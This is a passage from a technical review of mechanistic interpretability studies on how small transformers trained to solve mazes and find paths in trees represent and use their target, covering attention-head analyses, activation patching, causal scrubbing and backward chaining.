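Stan's failed removals are not evidence of whether its connection features matter. Testing a removal requires a prompt that contains the extra connection, which makes the prompt four tokens longer. Stan, which uses learned position vectors, couldn't solve mazes with more connections than those in its training data, so it failed on these prompts for reasons unrelated to the edit.

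Adding a connection through the SAE avoids the problem because it doesn't lengthen the prompt. Stan's 35% is notable because the model could sometimes use an added connection that would have made it fail if the prompt had listed it. Its difficulty with larger mazes therefore comes at least partly from prompt length rather than the number of connections.

Only Terry can be used to compare adding with removing, because its rotary scheme lets it handle longer prompts to some extent. Spies and colleagues report that adding was consistently more effective. They suggest that the models rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent.

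The format of the prompt may also explain the difference. Walls have no tokens, so nothing in the prompt contradicts an added connection, whereas a removed connection is still written there. The edit clears the connection's feature at the semicolons, but heads in later layers could still attend to the positions of its two cells and pair them again. If so, also editing the activations at those positions might make removal work better.

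### Stan's two-feature code and the earlier probe edits

The shared feature in Stan may explain why Spies and colleagues succeeded after earlier edits with probes had failed. Ivanitskiy's team had some reason to expect probe directions to work, because other researchers had used them to change the moves of a transformer trained on the board game Othello.

At the semicolon after a connection $e$, part of Stan's activation has roughly the form

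$$g\,s + c\,f_e,$$

where $s$ is the direction of the shared feature, $f_e$ is the direction specific to the connection, and $g$ and $c$ are their strengths. A probe trained to detect the connection gives the experimenter only one direction, which may be a mixture $f_e + \alpha s$. That is fine for reading, but adding $k$ units of it to the activation changes the specific feature by $k$ and the shared one by $\alpha k$. The edit then disturbs something that all the connections have in common.

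Such mixtures seem to occur in Stan. To match the SAE's directions with what the heads write, Spies's team had to combine each specific direction with −0.6 times the shared one. Adding 10 units of a connection along the combined direction would therefore subtract 6 units from the shared feature. The team suspects that the shared feature arises because Stan doesn't fully separate a connection from its position in the prompt. Terry has no shared feature, so a single direction is enough to edit a connection in that model.

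This account is based on Stan, though, and the published wall probes read jirpy's activations at a different token. If the earlier edits were also made at the final marker, they may have failed simply because they changed only one copy of the maze, and the path positions could still get the connections from the list itself. The failures therefore don't rule out that jirpy uses the layout.

### The target stayed the same

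All of these edits changed connections while keeping the target fixed. A successful edit shows that the later layers use the connection features to compute the path. It doesn't show that the network took the new opening because of the target's position, since a network that tends to take any new opening would do the same.

Two prompts with different targets could distinguish these possibilities. Suppose an experimenter opens the wall between (1,0) and (2,0) in the 3×3 maze, with the origin at (1,0). The opening leads straight to a target at (2,0), but for a target at (1,1), the route through the opening takes five steps and the old route takes three. A network that combines the edited layout with the target should use the opening only when the target is (2,0).

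Spies and colleagues describe no feature that represents the target. Their appendix illustrates several kinds of features besides those for connections, and the same kinds occur in both models. The most common are spread over many tokens and hard to interpret. They say little about the route, noting only that features involved in representing the path complicated the search for connection features. They don't isolate or edit these path features.

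This is little evidence about whether a target feature exists, because the search for connections was done at the semicolons, where causal masking prevents the activations from depending on the target. The same method should work at the target token and the positions after it, with decision trees that predict the target cell instead of a connection. Editing the target would then mean switching one feature off and another on, and in the experiments on connections, switching features off worked less reliably than switching them on.

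## Tracing the target token through the attention heads

Only attention heads can carry the target from the prompt to the positions where the model writes the path, so another way to find the target in the model is to check what the heads attend to. Ivanitskiy and colleagues tried this in hallway, their small model for forkless mazes. Hallway has six layers of four heads each, or 24 heads in total, compared with 192 in jirpy. Layers are numbered from zero, so layer 1 is hallway's second layer and layer 5 is its last.

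### Scoring a head by its direct effect

They used direct logit attribution to choose heads for closer inspection. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so each token's logit is, apart from some rescaling, a sum with one term per component. Each term is the dot product of the component's output with a vector for that token. *Decision Transformer Interpretability* splits the logits the same way for a network that chooses between going forward, left and right.

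One such term means little by itself, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. What matters is how much a head raises the correct token compared with the alternatives. For head $h$ in layer $l$, Ivanitskiy's team computed

$$C_{l,h} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(p,c) \in \mathcal{D}} \mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(R_{l,h}(p)\big) \cdot \big(E(c) - r(c)\big), \qquad r(c) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{V}|-1} \sum_{t \neq c} E(t).$$

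Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of prompts $p$, each with its correct next token $c$. $R_{l,h}(p)$ is the head's output, LayerNorm is the rescaling, $E(t)$ is the vector for token $t$, and $r(c)$ is the average vector of all tokens in the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$ except $c$. The team calls this choice of reference unusual.

An invented example shows why the reference matters. Suppose the path in the 3×3 maze has reached the fork at (1,2) and the target is (2,0), so the correct next token is (2,2). The vocabulary has four tokens, each vector has two numbers, and there is no rescaling. Head A outputs the vector (1, 0) and head B outputs (0, 1).

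| Token | Vector | Effect of head A | Effect of head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2), the correct exit | (2, 1) | +2 | +1 |
| (0,2), the other exit | (2, −1) | +2 | −1 |
| (0,0) | (−2, 0.5) | −2 | +0.5 |
| end marker | (0, 0.5) | 0 | +0.5 |

The vectors of the three wrong tokens average to (0, 0), so head A scores 2 and head B scores 1. But head A raises both exits equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. If the reference were the other exit instead of this average, head A would score 0 and head B would score 2. A head can therefore score highly on the published measure just by favouring open neighbours, whatever the target is. Even in a maze without forks, this affects the first step when the origin is partway along the corridor and so has two exits.

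The method also measures only direct effects. If a head in layer 1 matters because later heads use its output, its score can be zero even though the model can't solve mazes without it.

### The head that attends to TARGET_END

Ivanitskiy and colleagues applied the method to single-token sub-tasks, such as predicting the first step, a random later step or the end marker, and looked at where individual heads attend. They found that layer 1, head 2 consistently attends to TARGET_END, the marker that closes the target region, in every sub-task. This includes sub-tasks where the target is irrelevant, such as predicting the token after the path's opening marker, which is always the origin.

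Oddly, the head attends to the marker instead of the target cell just before it. The team hypothesizes that the head is part of an induction head that works in reverse. If a sequence contains A B and later A again, an ordinary induction head attends from the second A to B, and the model predicts B. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) identifies such heads by how strongly they attend to the position after the earlier occurrence of the current token. In the reversed version, a later head would attend to the position before TARGET_END and pick up the target there.

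The team doesn't explain how the two heads would work together, but layer 1, head 2 could copy the position of TARGET_END to the path, and a later head could use this to attend to the target, one position earlier. The target has no fixed position in the prompt because the connection list varies in length, but TARGET_END is easy to find because it is the same token in every maze.

A simpler explanation is that TARGET_END already contains the target by layer 1. A head in layer 0 would only have to copy the preceding token to the marker. Layer 1, head 2 could then move the target to the path in a single step, and no later head would have to find it. The first-layer heads that Spies and colleagues found in Stan and Terry do something very similar when they copy cells to the semicolon one or three tokens later. (A transformer trained on trees also copies the goal to the position where its path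 begins.) But these heads are only a precedent, because Stan and Terry are different models from hallway and the heads handle connections.

Another possibility is that the head does very little. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so even a head that contributes nothing has to attend to some token, and a marker that occurs once in every prompt would be a convenient default. The head attends to TARGET_END whether or not the next token depends on the target, which fits this explanation at least as well as the others.

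### Experiments that would decide between them

The most direct test is activation patching with two prompts that differ only in the target. In a corridor that runs (0,0), (0,1), (0,2), (1,2), (2,2), with the origin at (0,2), the correct first step is (0,1) if the target is (0,0) and (1,2) if the target is (2,2). The experimenter runs the model on the prompt with target (0,0) but, at every position after the target, replaces the output of layer 1, head 2 with that head's output from the prompt with target (2,2).

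If TARGET_END contains the target and the head carries it to the path, the first step should switch to (1,2). If the head only locates the marker, its output should be nearly the same for both prompts, because the marker is in the same place, and the swap should change nothing. The next experiment would then be to patch what the later heads take from the target token itself. Hallway has to solve both prompts before the swap, because otherwise a null result could mean that it doesn't use the target to choose its turns.

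Ablation, which removes a head's contribution, can also help, but the result depends on what replaces the output. The experimenter can substitute the head's average output over many targets in the same maze, or set the output to zero. The three explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Swap in the output for another target | Average over targets | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head copies the target from the marker | path follows the new target | performance falls | performance falls |
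| Head locates the marker for a later head | no change | no change | performance falls |
| Head has no real function | no change | no change | no change |

The last column is the least reliable. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) cautions that setting a head to zero gives later layers inputs outside the range they had in training, so performance could fall for that reason alone. Replacing the head's output with its output from a maze with one fewer connection would better distinguish the second explanation from the third. The marker is four tokens earlier in that prompt, so a later head that depends on the copied position should miss the target by four tokens.

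*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes another kind of ablation that looks well suited to this problem. The experimenter first runs the model normally and records all its attention weights, then removes the head in a second run while keeping those weights fixed. If layer 1, head 2 only directs a later head's attention, removing it this way should do no harm. But removing it could also do no harm if the head carries the target itself and the later heads use the target only to decide where to attend.

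Blocking attention from TARGET_END to the target cell in layer 0 would also test the simpler explanation. Only the four heads of layer 0 operate before layer 1, so if none of them copies the target to TARGET_END, head 2 of layer 1 can't read it there.

### When attention itself depends on the target

Attention maps alone can sometimes show that a component uses the target. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to output shortest paths in graphs of up to ten nodes. Their prompts resemble the maze format, with a list of edges, each ending in an edge token, followed by the source and the target. They found that some second-layer heads attend to edges containing the current node and others to edges containing the target.

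They measured this at the source node, on paths of at least four nodes. In the model with four heads, the target head's normalized attention averaged 0.868 on edges that contain the target and 0.036 on other edges, a ratio of about 24. The head for the current node had a ratio of about 26. With only two heads per layer, the division was much less sharp, and the target head's ratio was 1.9.

The edges come before the target in the prompt, so under causal masking the edge tokens can't contain information about which node is the target. For the head to pick out the right edges, information about the target must already be at the path position, and the first layer must have moved it there. Hallway's attention maps don't support the same inference, because layer 1, head 2 attends to TARGET_END whichever cell is the target.

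Cohen and colleagues didn't ablate the attention heads either, so the maps don't show how much the choice of the next node depends on those heads. Models with a single head per layer also learned the task, so a dedicated target head isn't necessary for it.

### Heads for following the corridor

The best-documented head in hallway, layer 5, head 3, has no clear connection to the target. At random points along the path, it attends mostly to cells one step away from the current cell along open passages, so Ivanitskiy and colleagues call it an adjacency head. In a sample of 200, nearly all its attention went to these cells, although some went to cells at other odd path lengths. They explain this by the geometry of the grid, where two side-by-side cells are always an odd number of steps apart, even if a wall separates them. In the 3×3 maze, for example, (1,0) and (2,0) are side by side but seven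 steps apart. The head therefore sometimes attends to adjacent cells across a wall.

The team's May 2023 plan, *understanding mesa optimization using toy models*, had predicted something like this. It distinguished heads that attend to all neighbouring cells from a circuit that also takes the walls into account. It argued that the circuit would need at least two attention layers, to find the current cell in the connection list and then the cell on the other side of the connector. A head in the last layer that follows open passages fits that description.

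It also shows that the hallway model gets information about walls from somewhere, even though probes can't clearly decode the maze from its activations. The model may look up the neighbours of the current cell at each step. That is almost enough in a corridor, where the cell has at most two open neighbours and the path has just come from one of them. The model doesn't need the target until the path has to stop.

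Layer 5, head 0 may help the model stop at the target. It attends to earlier mentions of the current cell throughout the sequence, but mainly to the one between the target markers. The team notes that it plays no part in predicting the origin, because the current token at that point is a marker, not a cell. They don't point out that the current cell can appear between the target markers only if it is the target. Attention to that position would therefore signal that the path has reached the target.

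If layer 5, head 0 does work this way, the hallway model could stop correctly without layer 1, head 2, because layer 5, head 0 compares the current cell with the target directly. This could be tested by averaging out each head separately and scoring the model's predictions of the first step and the end marker. Layer 5, head 0 should affect stopping but not turning. The first-step scores would also show whether layer 1, head 2 helps choose the initial direction, which is the only real choice in a maze without forks.

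All the evidence about these heads is correlational so far, as the team acknowledges. They left ablations for future work, and the abstract of *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* describes the evidence for adjacency heads as preliminary.

### Neighbouring cells in jirpy

The published evidence on path-following in jirpy comes from the Tuned Lens. After the first layer, the activations contain considerable information about whether the next token will be a cell. A preference for connected cells appears after layer 2 and strengthens in later layers.

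Ivanitskiy and colleagues suggest that adjacency heads may be responsible for this strengthening. But they identified those heads in the hallway model. The jirpy model may well have similar heads, but no one has identified them yet.

The measurement also doesn't account for the target. It compares connected cells with unconnected ones, and at a fork the correct and incorrect exits are both connected. A model that never crossed a wall but chose exits at random could therefore produce the same curves. It would be more informative to compare the exit that leads to the target with the exits that don't. The combined effect of the target and the maze would first become visible at the layer where the correct exit starts to score higher than the others.

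### The target head and the decoded maze belong to different models

No published model in the maze work has been shown to store the maze, fetch the target and then choose its route. The head that attends to TARGET_END is in hallway, which was trained on mazes without forks and has no clear linear representation of the maze. The maze can be decoded from jirpy, but the team reports no target head in that model. They probed both models only for walls.

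Hallway is also a poor model for studying how a target affects turns. Even with layer 1, head 2, it chooses its first step less accurately than a rule that ignores the target.

*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) lists the decodable maze and the adjacency heads together as properties of transformers trained on mazes, but doesn't mention that they come from different models. It also credits the findings to another group.

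Still, a model could plausibly have a target head without a decodable maze representation. Beckmann and colleagues tracked a taxi model during training and found that it developed its goal compass and its preference for legal moves before it could reliably tell individual intersections apart. But they established the compass's role by intervening on it.

No one appears to have published an ablation of layer 1, head 2 since 2023, or a probe for the target in hallway or jirpy. Spies and colleagues patched attention heads in Stan and Terry, but only to trace how the models encode connections. A successful target probe would be useful but limited evidence. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), interventions with a probe for the network's next target changed its action accordingly in only 4.6% of cases on average.

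The natural next model to examine is jirpy, because the maze can be decoded from it and some of its turns very probably depend on the target. According to Ivanitskiy and colleagues' poster, the code and models are publicly available, so no new model would need to be trained. An experimenter could change only the target in the prompt, record which of the 192 heads change their output at a fork, and patch those heads one at a time and then in groups.

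## Testing for backward search from the goal

No one has yet traced how a maze model processes the target, from reading the prompt to choosing a turn. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, did this for a transformer that finds paths in trees. They concluded that the model uses backward chaining: it starts at the goal (the usual term for the target in work on trees and graphs) and steps back from each node to the one before it until it reaches the current position.

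Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues (2023) began *Interpreting Planning in Transformers* at a hackathon. They trained a six-layer model on trees and noticed that each successive early layer attended to edges further back from the goal. They also swapped activations between runs on pairs of prompts with the same tree but different goals, and measured the effect at the first node where the two paths diverge. Swapping the vector at the goal token had a large effect before the first layer and little effect after it. Swapping the vector at the path position had a very large effect. This suggests that the first layer copies the goal to the path position and that the model hardly uses the goal token afterwards, though the role of the last two layers remained unclear.

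### Paths in a tree

A tree in this task consists of nodes and directed edges, each running from a parent to a child. One node, the root, has no parent, and every other node has exactly one. Nodes without children are leaves. Brinkmann and colleagues used binary trees, in which no node has more than two children, with 16 nodes each. The goal is always a leaf, and the model has to output the path from the root to it. One of Brinkmann and colleagues' examples looks like this:

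```
                 10
         ┌───────┴───────┐
         3               14
     ┌───┴───┐       ┌───┴───┐
     7       1       4       8
   ┌─┴─┐     │       │       │
   6   5     15      0       12
   │         │     ┌─┴─┐
   13        9     2   11
```

The prompt lists the 15 edges, parent first, and then gives the goal and the root. The maze format also puts the edge list before the goal. Each node has two tokens, one for when it is a parent and one for when it is a child. If the goal is 9, the correct output is 3, 1, 15, 9.

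The first step is the hard part because the path from node 10 can go to 3 or 14, and only the edges much further down show which of them leads to 9. The model therefore has to work out most of the route before it outputs anything.

Models learn to output the path from leaf to root much more easily than the path from root to leaf. Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, trained a two-layer attention-only model on leaf-to-root paths, where each step only requires looking up a node's one parent. It reached 99.7% accuracy after two passes through the training data. The same kind of model reached only 54% on root-to-leaf paths after 50 passes. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) similarly argues theoretically that a model has to find the leaf-to-root path first and then reverse it to output the root-to-leaf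 path.

Brinkmann's model has six layers with one attention head each and 1.2 million parameters, about as many as hallway. It was trained on 150,000 trees with shuffled edge lists and solved 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees. Maltoni and Ferrara note that the published code scores single tokens, although the paper describes a score for whole paths. They retrained the model, scored whole paths and got 99.9%, so the scoring method makes little difference to the result.

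### Climbing one edge per layer

According to Brinkmann and colleagues, who number the layers from 1, the model finds the next node in three stages:

1. The head in layer 1 copies each parent to the position of its child in the edge list. The vector for 9 in the edge 15 → 9 then also contains 15.
2. The same head copies the goal to the current path position.
3. In each later layer, the head at the path position attends to the edge whose child is the node found last, and copies that edge's parent to the path position.

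They call the heads in the third stage deduction heads. A deduction head finds the earlier occurrence of a token and retrieves what came before it, which in this format is the parent, whereas an induction head retrieves what followed it.

For the tree above, with the path still at the root, the heads would write these nodes at the path position:

| Layer | Goal 9 | Goal 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 12 |
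| 2 | 15 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | |

The same edges lead to different next steps depending on the goal. With goal 9, the climb reaches the current node, 10, from node 3, so the next step is 3. With goal 12, it reaches node 10 from node 14, so the next step is 14. After the model outputs 3 with goal 9, it repeats the climb at the new path position, this time from 9 to 3, and outputs 1.

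Layer 1 does the copying, so the model can climb at most five edges this way, one in each of the remaining five layers. If the climb reaches the current node sooner, the remaining heads stop acting as deduction heads. Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesized that the feed-forward parts detect when this happens. A transformer could look ahead by more than one edge per layer. In a construction from *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026), each added layer doubles how far the model can look ahead.

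### Probes for the edges and the goal

Brinkmann and colleagues first used linear probes to check the two copying stages, with 8,000 examples for training and 8,000 for testing. They report F1 scores, which account for both false alarms and misses and equal 1 for a perfect probe.

| What the probe predicts | Position | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole edge | child | 0.11 | 1.00 |
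| Whole edge | parent | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Goal | path | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The parent's position stays uninformative because the child comes after it. At the path position, the token's embedding depends on which node the path has reached. The goal can't be read from that position until the layer 1 head copies it there.

The weights of the first two heads fit this account. Brinkmann and colleagues multiplied out the relevant matrices and found that the layer 1 head attends from each child to the parent just before it, and from positions after the goal to position 45, which holds the goal. The layer 2 head matches the copied goal to the same node among the children in the list. The feed-forward parts make this analysis intractable from layer 3 on.

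This copying is easier than it would be in a maze because every tree has 15 edges, so the goal is always at the same position and the head can locate it by position alone. A maze model has to locate the target some other way, perhaps through the marker that hallway's head attends to.

The probes don't show that the later layers use the copied goal, or that they climb from it.

### Causal scrubbing

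Brinkmann's team tested for backward search using causal scrubbing, a method introduced in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. The researcher first states what a component is supposed to represent, then replaces its activation on one input with its activation on another input for which the represented thing is the same. If the statement is right, the model should still perform well after any such swap.

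The hypothesis is that the head in layer $\ell$ writes the node $\ell - 1$ edges above the goal. In the drawn tree with goal 9, the head in layer 3 should write node 1. To test this, the experimenter finds another tree in which node 1 is also two edges above the goal, though the goal and the rest of the tree may differ. The experimenter then replaces the head's output in the original run with its output from the second tree. If the head also passes on other information that the model uses, such as which edge it has just climbed, the swap should make the model's predictions worse.

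They measured the damage by the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct tokens little probability:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}.$$

$L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is the loss after the swap, $L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss of the intact model, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss of a model that gives every token the same score. A swap that leaves the loss unchanged recovers 100%, but the percentage can be negative if the swap makes the model confidently wrong.

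For paths of up to five edges, the swaps recovered close to 100%. On longer paths, the hypothesis still explained most of what the heads in the first four layers do, but swapping the outputs of the last two heads made the model give wrong answers with high confidence. Those two heads must do something besides climbing when the goal is far away.

Close to 100% is a high score for this method. Redwood Research's explanation of a model that checks whether brackets balance scored between 72% and 88%, depending on how specific the claims were. An initial, simple account of induction heads scored 35%. But Brinkmann and colleagues used an easier test. They tested the heads one by one, while Redwood's algorithm makes every swap that a hypothesis allows, throughout the network, at the same time.

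The hypothesis would also pass this test if the later layers didn't use a head's output at all, because every swap would then be harmless. That can't be true of all the heads here, since with one head per layer the path position has no other way to get information about the tree, but it could be true of a particular head. A good control would be to swap in the output from a tree with a *different* node at that height and check that the path changes.

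### A pattern in the training trees

Redwood Research also points out that causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. The tree data contain such a pair.

Maltoni and Ferrara found that the program that generated the trees builds the path to the goal first and then attaches the remaining nodes in order of their numbers. As a result, a parent that isn't on the path always has a lower number than its children, so any edge from a higher number to a lower one must start on the path. A model could use this pattern to find parts of the path without using the goal.

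Causal scrubbing wouldn't distinguish between a head that climbs from the goal and one that finds the path from the numbering. The path to the goal is the specially built path, so both heads would write the same nodes, such as the one two edges above the goal, and both would pass.

Models do use the pattern when the task allows it. In a variant of the task, Maltoni and Ferrara removed one edge from each tree and trained a model to answer only whether the root still leads to the given leaf. It reached 80–90% accuracy on trees with the pattern and about 50–60%, close to guessing, on trees without it.

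Still, the pattern probably doesn't explain the backward chaining. Maltoni and Ferrara removed it before training their own path-finding model and report that the model works the same way, though they relied on inspecting attention and activations and don't describe repeating the swaps. The hackathon experiment is also hard to explain by numbering, because its prompt pairs had the same tree and differed only in the goal. Some of the published attention diagrams come from trees that break the pattern.

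### Paths longer than five edges

Another of Brinkmann and colleagues' examples has a path of ten edges: 12, 10, 0, 8, 1, 5, 11, 7, 4, 13, 15. The root, 12, is the only fork. Its other child, 14, leads to a chain of four more nodes. Only the first of the ten steps is a choice, and to get it right the model has to connect the root with a goal ten edges away. Climbing five edges from 15 reaches node 5, which is not enough to tell whether 5 lies below 10 or below 14.

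Brinkmann and colleagues found that the model also climbs the tree at other positions in the prompt. These positions hold commas and similar tokens that carry no information about the tree, or tokens whose information the model has already copied elsewhere. The researchers call these register tokens because the model uses them as working memory. At each one, the model starts from a node other than the goal, called a subgoal, and collects the nodes above it. In the last layers, the path position can copy these stretches and join them to its own. For instance, if a register contained the stretch 10, 0, 8, 1, 5, it would overlap at node 5 with the climb from the goal, and the next step would have to be 10.

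They call this path merging. To find which registers matter for a given prediction, they blocked attention from the path position to the registers in the last two layers. They don't explain in detail how the heads recognize the overlap and join the stretches. A year later, Maltoni and Ferrara still list this as unresolved.

### Testing the registers

The first test again used a probe. Attention in this model is nearly all-or-nothing, so the researchers could use the attention weights to determine which nodes each register should have collected. They trained a linear probe to predict the edges connecting those nodes from the register's activations after layer 4, and it reached an F1 score of 92.82%.

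The probe's labels came from the heads' attention, so its result is more a check on the attention maps than an independent finding. It confirms that what the heads attend to also reaches the register, but it doesn't show that the path position uses it.

In the second test, the researchers looked at nodes with more than one child. They replaced the registers' activations after layer 4 with those from another tree and measured how much this changed the logit of the correct next node compared with the alternative. They did this in ten runs of 1,000 samples each. The swap had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, a minimal effect at five edges, and a large effect beyond that.

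This fits the scrubbing results well. Within five edges the model needs only the climb at the path position, and it starts to depend on the registers at about the distance where that climb reaches its limit. The swap has no effect at short distances, which also shows that it doesn't simply break the model. On long paths, the swap didn't fully account for the predictions, which also depended on something the researchers traced to a simpler rule.

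### A fallback that hardly needs the goal

The heads in layers 5 and 6 also raise the scores of any children of the current node that aren't leaves. Brinkmann and colleagues worked this out from the heads' weights and their direct effect on the logits. The two heads attend to every edge in the list except those that start at the current node. Each edge they attend to lowers its child's score and raises its parent's score, and each node already on the path lowers its own score.

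Suppose that the path in the first tree has reached node 3 and that every edge counts equally. Node 7 gets +2 because it has two children and the edge leading into it is exempt, since that edge starts at 3. Node 1 has one child and gets +1. Node 15 gets +1 as the parent of 9 and −1 as the child of 1, for a total of 0. A leaf such as 13 gets −1. The rule therefore favours 7 over 1. If the goal is 9, moving to 7 is wrong, and the backward chaining has to outweigh the rule.

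The rule is more useful on long paths. A path of ten edges uses 11 of the 16 nodes, so only five are left for side branches, and many of these branches are single leaves. Because the goal is far away, the correct child can't be a leaf, so avoiding leaves is often enough to find it. But at the one fork in the ten-edge example, nodes 10 and 14 have one child each, so the rule doesn't distinguish between them.

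Maltoni and Ferrara saw something similar early in training, when their model had more trouble with medium-length paths than with the longest ones. They think this is because trees with medium-length paths are more balanced and contain more forks.

Probe results support the idea that information about children arrives late. At the path position, Brinkmann and colleagues could not decode the current node's children at all after layer 4, but the F1 score reached 47.88% after layer 5 and 98.20% after layer 6. The F1 score for decoding whether the children are leaves rose from zero after layer 4 to 49.71% after layer 5 and 95.76% after layer 6.

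They also repeated the causal scrubbing but left alone whatever the heads in the last two layers took from the registers and from the child positions in the edge list. This time they recovered most of the performance on paths of all lengths. But deduction heads also get the parents from the child positions, so the exception preserves the climb, the merging and the fallback together, and the result can't show how much each contributes. It does show that these two heads get little of importance from anywhere else.

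### Which parts depend on the goal

Only part of this circuit qualifies as a target representation. The goal determines the climb at the path position, but it doesn't affect the joined edges in the list, because they come before the goal in the prompt.

The same is true of the registers. In the published examples, they are mostly at positions 36 to 44, before the goal at position 45, though one diagram labels position 45 itself as a register. A register's subgoal depends mainly on its position. The register at position 36, for example, usually starts from node 6 whatever the goal is, but switches to another node if 6 is a leaf or hasn't appeared in the list yet. The preference for node 6 can be read from the model's weights.

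Changing only the goal in the prompt therefore leaves the stretches stored before it exactly the same. It changes the climb from the goal, and so which stretch the path position can join on. If patching the registers makes the path go wrong, they hold information about the tree that the model needs, which an experimenter might easily mistake for information about the goal.

The goal probably affects when backward chaining outweighs the fallback, but the fallback itself uses only the edges and the current node, so it would favour the same child for any goal. On long paths, some correct turns may therefore depend little or not at all on the goal, even in a model that solves nearly every tree. Prompt pairs that differ only in the goal would reveal this at forks where the correct child has fewer children than the other one.

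The evidence that the goal determines the turn is therefore strongest for paths of up to five edges. On these paths, the copied goal can be decoded, the heads behave as the climbing hypothesis predicts, and the registers make almost no difference. On longer paths, it is less clear how much the goal contributes to each turn.

### Limits of the tree experiments

Brinkmann and colleagues trained the model on shuffled edge lists but analyzed in detail only lists in backward order, which start with the edges at the leaves and end with those at the root. They say other orders seem to produce similar mechanisms with minor variations, such as different registers.

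In the hackathon report, Sheshadri and colleagues saw that the edges can collect information about the nodes above them. If 7 → 14 comes before 14 → 10 in the list, the position of 10 can also hold information about 7. This can't happen in backward order, because the edge above always comes later. Analyzing only backward lists makes the circuit easier to read, but it removes a shortcut that the model may use on ordinary shuffled prompts.

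Brinkmann and colleagues also mention the separate tokens for parents and children as a simplification, but this one seems harmless. Maltoni and Ferrara used the same token for both roles, and their model learned the task just as well, since a node's position within a pair already shows whether it is the parent.

Because the goal is always a leaf, the experiments provide little evidence about how the model decides when to stop. It could stop correctly whenever it reaches a node with no children, without comparing that node with the goal.

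### From trees to mazes

The biggest difference is that a tree's edges have a direction. Each node has one parent, and following it always leads toward the root, where the path starts. A deduction head therefore has only one possible next node at each step.

A maze connection has no direction. In the 3×3 maze of the first section, with the origin at (1,0) and the target at (2,0), a backward search would start well, from (2,0) to (2,1) and on to (2,2). Even there it would have to avoid stepping back to the cell it came from, which is listed as a neighbour like any other. At (1,2) it would meet a fork:

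```
(0,0)---(0,1)   (0,2)
  |       |       |
(1,0)   (1,1)---(1,2)
                  |
(2,0)---(2,1)---(2,2)
```

From (1,2), the backward search can continue to (1,1), which leads to the origin, or to (0,2), a dead end. The connections at (1,2) don't show which cell leads to the origin, so the search would have to follow both or get the direction from somewhere else.

A loop-free maze becomes a directed tree once the origin is fixed, with each cell's parent being its neighbour on the way to the origin. The directions depend on the origin, so if it were at (0,2), the connection between (0,2) and (1,2) would point the other way. The tree prompt gives the direction with every edge, but the maze prompt gives the origin only after the connection list. Because of causal masking, the model can't store the directions at the list's positions. It would have to work them out at the few positions after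 the list, or search without them.

Distance is also a problem. If a maze model used its first layer for copying and then traced the path back one step per layer, Stan and Terry could cover five steps and jirpy eleven. Even the path in the small example takes seven. At many forks, a maze model would therefore need something like path merging or a different method, such as expanding the sets of cells reachable from each end until they meet.

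Accuracy on long paths doesn't show whether the maze models search backward. Jirpy does about as well on long paths as on short ones, which would be surprising if it only climbed one step per layer. But the tree model does climb one step per layer, and it still solves nearly all its trees because of the registers and the fallback.

One result in the hackathon report comes closer to mazes. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained a model with four heads per layer on graphs in which every node can be reached from every other. These graphs can have several predecessors for a node and several routes to the goal. In the first three layers, they found a head that copies the goal to the path, one that attends to edges one step before the goal, and one that attends to edges two steps before the goal. So backward steps don't require each node to have a single parent. But the evidence consists of attention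 patterns, the edges still have directions, and the report doesn't show how the model keeps track of several routes.

A simple test would be to retrain the tree model with the two nodes of each edge in random order and one token per node. The prompt would still name the root, so every tree would have the same solution as before, but the model would have to infer which node of each edge is the parent. If the retrained model still had deduction heads, backward chaining would be a much more plausible mechanism for mazes.

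The scrubbing test could also be run directly on jirpy. The experimenter would pair mazes whose correct paths have the same cell a given number of steps before the target and, at a fork, swap one layer's attention output between the two mazes. Swapping all 16 of the layer's heads together would be safer than swapping one, because a single step of the search might be spread over several heads. As a control, the experimenter would make the same swap between mazes with different cells at that distance. If jirpy searches backward, the matched swaps should not change its turns, but the mismatched ones should.

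## Checking for other ways of using the target

A network can use its target at every turn without working backward from it. Other path-finding transformers appear to look up which nodes lead to the target, compare distances to it, or check whether it belongs to a set of reachable nodes. If jirpy takes the right exit when only the target changes, that doesn't show whether it uses backward chaining or one of these other mechanisms.

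### A graph in the prompt or in the weights

The maze models and the tree model that searches backward receive a new layout with every prompt. Several of the models below instead learned a single fixed graph during training. Their prompts contain only a start and a target, so information about the graph's connections has to come from the models' weights.

If the graph is fixed, a network can learn during training which nodes lead to each target and then look this up. A maze model can't do that, because the route between the same two cells changes from maze to maze. It would have to use the connection list to work out which cells lead to the target, within its few layers.

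The difference also affects how to interpret a probe result. In a fixed graph, the target token's embedding can already contain information about the route before any layer has run, whereas in a maze it can contain the cell's position on the grid but nothing about the walls.

### Looking up which nodes lead to the target

*ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studies models that memorize a directed graph and then output a path from a start to a target. It describes an ideal algorithm that, at each step, lists the nodes the current node has an edge to, keeps those that can reach the target, and picks one at random.

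Suppose the graph has the edges 1→2, 1→3, 2→4 and 3→5, the path is at node 1 and the target is 5. A transformer can run the algorithm by adding two scores for each candidate node $k$:

$$\text{logit}(k) = M_{i,k} + V_{t,k}.$$

Here $i$ is the current node and $t$ is the target. The table $M$ records which nodes have edges between them, and $V$ records which nodes can reach which targets. In the example, the scores are:

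| Candidate next node | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
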